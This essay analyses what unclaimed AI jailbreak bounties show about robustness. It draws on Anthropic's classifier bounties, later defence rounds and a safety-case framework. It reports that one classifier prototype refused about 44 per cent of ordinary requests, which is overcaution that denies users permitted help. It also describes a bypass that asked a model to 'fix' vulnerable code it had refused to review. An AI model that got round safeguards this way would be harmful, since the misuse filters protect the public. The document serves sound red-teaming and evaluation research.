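Let f be the chance, before the bounty starts, that the model has a flaw of the kind the prize covers. Let d be the chance that, if the flaw exists, somebody finds it and the organiser accepts the report. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence, then takes three steps:

1. The prize can go unclaimed because there is no flaw, which has probability 1 − f, or because there is one and nobody claims for it, which has probability f(1 − d).
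2. The total chance of silence is the sum of these, 1 − fd.
3. The chance that a flaw exists, given silence, is the second part's share of the total: f(1 − d) / (1 − fd).

If the chance that a model has a hidden flaw is f = 0.5 before the contest, and the chance that entrants would find and report such a flaw is d, an unclaimed prize lowers the chance of a flaw to 0.09 when d is 0.9, but only to 0.47 when d is 0.1.

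The prize affects d because it determines who searches. In the two-person example used earlier to find the best prize, search costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000, and a searcher has a one-in-two chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If everyone initially thinks there is an even chance that the flaw exists, the prize is worth half as much to them as it would be if the flaw were certain, so a $40,000 prize attracts only the people that $20,000 would attract if the flaw were certain.

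| Prize | Entry threshold | Chance of a find, if the flaw exists | Chance of a hidden flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $1,212 | 12% | 0.47 |
| $20,000 | $4,444 | 40% | 0.38 |
| $40,000 | $8,000 | 64% | 0.26 |

The unclaimed $5,000 prize is almost no evidence that the model lacks the flaw, because most people skilled enough to win it would not try. No prize, however large, can bring the figure below 0.20 here, because both people may search and still miss the flaw.

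An unclaimed prize is also weaker evidence when a model has a reputation for being secure, because the same prize attracts fewer searchers. If everyone starts out thinking there is only a 10 per cent chance of a flaw, an unclaimed $40,000 prize lowers that estimate only to 8.3 per cent. The organiser would have to offer $200,000 to attract as many people as before, and if nobody claimed it, the estimate would fall to 3.8 per cent. If skilled red-teamers are becoming scarcer, as Gray Swan's Fredrikson believes, an unclaimed prize of a given size is also weaker evidence than it used to be.

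These figures assume that each hunter has an independent chance of success. If there is a 30 per cent chance that none of the hunters knows how to look for this kind of flaw, d cannot exceed 0.7 however many take part. If the probability of a flaw was 0.5 before the contest, an unclaimed prize then cannot lower it below 0.23.

### Silence that has nothing to do with robustness

Even when somebody finds a flaw, the organiser may never accept a report of it. If the crowd would find an existing flaw 90 per cent of the time, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that the finder reports it and the report qualifies, then d, the chance that an existing flaw leads to an accepted report, is 0.45. If the model had a 50 per cent chance of having a flaw before the contest, an unclaimed prize then leaves a 35 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, compared with 9 per cent if every find led to an accepted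 report.

Several of the design choices discussed earlier lower d in this way. Under a hidden scoring scale, a hunter with a borderline result can't tell whether it is worth writing up, and the organiser can decide afterwards that it fell short. A narrow scope gives hunters no reason to report anything outside it. OpenAI's public safety programme excludes jailbreaks, for example, so its small number of paid reports is no evidence about them. If a prompt injection works 5 per cent of the time and the rules require 50 per cent reproducibility, d is close to zero for that attack, and an unclaimed prize should not change beliefs about it.

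When a contest is confidential, the organiser can conclude more from it than the public can. OpenAI knows whether anyone has won its biology bounty, but the entrants have signed a non-disclosure agreement, so an outsider who hears nothing can't tell whether the prize is unclaimed or OpenAI paid it quietly.

### Anthropic's first bounty on its classifiers

Anthropic has published the fullest record of failed attempts to win a bounty. In the first bounty on its constitutional classifiers, the conversation filters described earlier, participants had two months to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

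*Constitutional Classifiers* counts 183 of the 405 people Anthropic invited as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Anthropic estimated their effort at 4,720 hours from usage logs calibrated against a survey of participants. The 90 per cent interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and people may have overstated their hours in the survey.

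No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, almost all of it for partial successes, because the reward grew with the number of questions answered. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions, but when Anthropic required the full detail of an unprotected model, no report succeeded on more than five.

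Willison, who writes a blog on software and AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also show worrying gaps. The objection applies more to the headline result than to the bounty, because Anthropic paid for partial jailbreaks and published how far they got.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so its robustness shows little about a product that people would want to use. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let participants see a little more text after the filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers, though the exploit would have worked just as well for an attacker.

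### Five quiet days in February 2025

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a protected model from 3 to 10 February 2025, using eight questions about chemical weapons. It offered no money until 5 February, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000, including awards to two who had not won an advertised prize. If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported that hundreds of people had tried and failed.

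The demonstration, which produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, gives a rough idea of how much evidence the lack of one in the first bounty provided. If hunters succeed at that rate throughout, the chance that they find none in H hours is e^(−H/3,700). For the first bounty's 4,720 hours, that is 28 per cent, so hunters could easily have found none even if the prototype had been no stronger than the system in the demonstration. For the 1,000 hours that Anthropic cited at the launch of Fable 5, the chance is 76 per cent.

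A rate based on one success is very uncertain, and the two tests had different questions and entry rules. The demonstration's automated grader also gave participants quick feedback that a real attacker wouldn't have. A second calculation, which doesn't use the demonstration, also suggests caution. If hunters find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on their success rate is still about one every 330 hours. At that rate, a crowd as busy as the one in February 2025 would find about 11 in a week.

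### What later rounds found

Cunningham and colleagues tested four later defences, with very different results. The table counts universal jailbreaks, meaning those that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The last column shows how often a bounty would find none if the defence were as weak as the previous generation, against which hunters found one universal jailbreak per 174,000 attempts.

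| Defence | Attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Chance of finding none if no stronger than the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 4 | — |
| Reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 1 | 27% |
| Adds a cheap first check | 569,000 | 0 | 4% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 0 | 32% |

On these numbers, the evidence from an unclaimed prize is strongest for the third defence, but experts outside the bounty broke it. Half a million attempts by one crowd did not make up for the skills it lacked.

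The lack of a universal jailbreak in the final version is weaker evidence, because a bounty of that size would find none about a third of the time even if the defence hadn't improved. The near misses are a little more informative. Hunters found one high-risk jailbreak, which answered more than five questions, whereas the previous generation's rate would predict 3.7. The chance of finding one or none at that rate is about 12 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues use the rate of high-risk jailbreaks as their main measure, which they can track before anyone wins the top prize. The rates are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic changed more than the defence between rounds.

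The person who found that high-risk jailbreak reported spending 30 hours on it, but everyone who attacked the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total. The effort per success was therefore nearly 60 times what the finder's hours alone would suggest.

### A flaw that the prize did not cover

Fable 5 showed that an unclaimed bounty can settle little when people disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Besides the bounty, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours on the new models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's account in Quartz (2026). When a researcher soon publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had come from other models and that the rest contained only general information already available elsewhere, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek.

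The bypass that led to export controls was narrow. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* gives the account of Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who says she was the only outside expert to read the report on the bypass. She says Fable 5 refused to do a security review of code with known vulnerabilities, but repaired the code when researchers asked it to "fix" it, and after further steps wrote scripts to test the repairs. She considers this ordinary defensive work, not a jailbreak.

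Nobody had disproved the claim about universal jailbreaks, but the government had a different concern. According to The Decoder, Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests, and conceded that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible".

### Bounty hunters in a safety case

A developer can use a bounty to measure how much effort an attack takes, which is more useful than knowing only whether anyone won. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could work for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

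The developer in the example has two groups of testers, hired contractors and members of the public in a bounty programme. Each tester tries to get the protected model to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many requests they get fulfilled against the time they spend. It uses these curves to estimate how much longer a novice with less than $30,000 would need to cause large-scale harm, and how many novices would give up.

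The argument fails if the testers are worse or less determined than the people they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues therefore require them to be more competent on average than novice attackers, and set conditions on their incentives and access:

- Bounty participants earn money only for fulfilling requests. Contractors get a wage plus a bonus for results, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest.
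- Contractors hold no shares in the developer, because a successful attack could delay a release from which shareholders would profit.
- Testers can use anything a novice could, including other AI models, jailbreaks posted online and a budget to buy them on black markets. They know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would.
- They may attempt requests in any order, resubmit answers and see a score each time. The developer doesn't ban their accounts during the main test, but adds the time a ban would cost an attacker to their total.

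A first-finder bounty with one large prize would meet few of these conditions. It would pay nothing for partial progress, and without a record of hours the developer couldn't draw a curve for the people who failed. Anthropic's later rounds come closer to meeting them, since they paid by the number of questions answered and asked for time estimates.

Clymer and colleagues also want testing to continue after release, possibly as a standing bounty. If the estimated risk approached the limit, the developer would have a month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. They describe the simulation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and the approach doesn't suit harms that an attacker could cause with a few requests.

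### What an organiser should publish

An outsider can't estimate d from the statement that nobody won. To make silence readable, an organiser should publish at least the following:

- The prize, including partial awards and the date of any change. Anthropic's demonstration offered no money for its first two days, so those days are weaker evidence than the rest.
- The number of active participants, with a definition. Counting everyone invited to Anthropic's first bounty would have more than doubled the apparent size of the crowd.
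- The hours they spent, with the method of estimation and a range. Attempts alone are a poor guide, because one person with a script can make thousands.
- The rules on scope, scoring, reproducibility and secrecy, and whether the version tested is the one customers use.
- The number of rejected reports in each category. Of the 113 reports in Anthropic's first bounty, reviewers marked 17 as not applicable, and the analysis left out nine more that attacked the wrong subject and two that resubmissions had replaced. The most important category would be attacks that worked but broke a rule.

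The organiser should also commit to announcing every round before it starts. Suppose each bounty has a 28 per cent chance of going unclaimed despite a weak defence, as in the calculation for Anthropic's prototype. A developer that ran three and publicised only the unclaimed ones would have a 63 per cent chance of having at least one to publicise.

The organiser could also add a comparison group by randomly assigning half the participants to an older defence with known weaknesses, under the same rules and prizes. This would show whether the participants could break anything. If neither half claimed a prize, that would suggest the participants were too unskilled or too poorly paid to test either defence.
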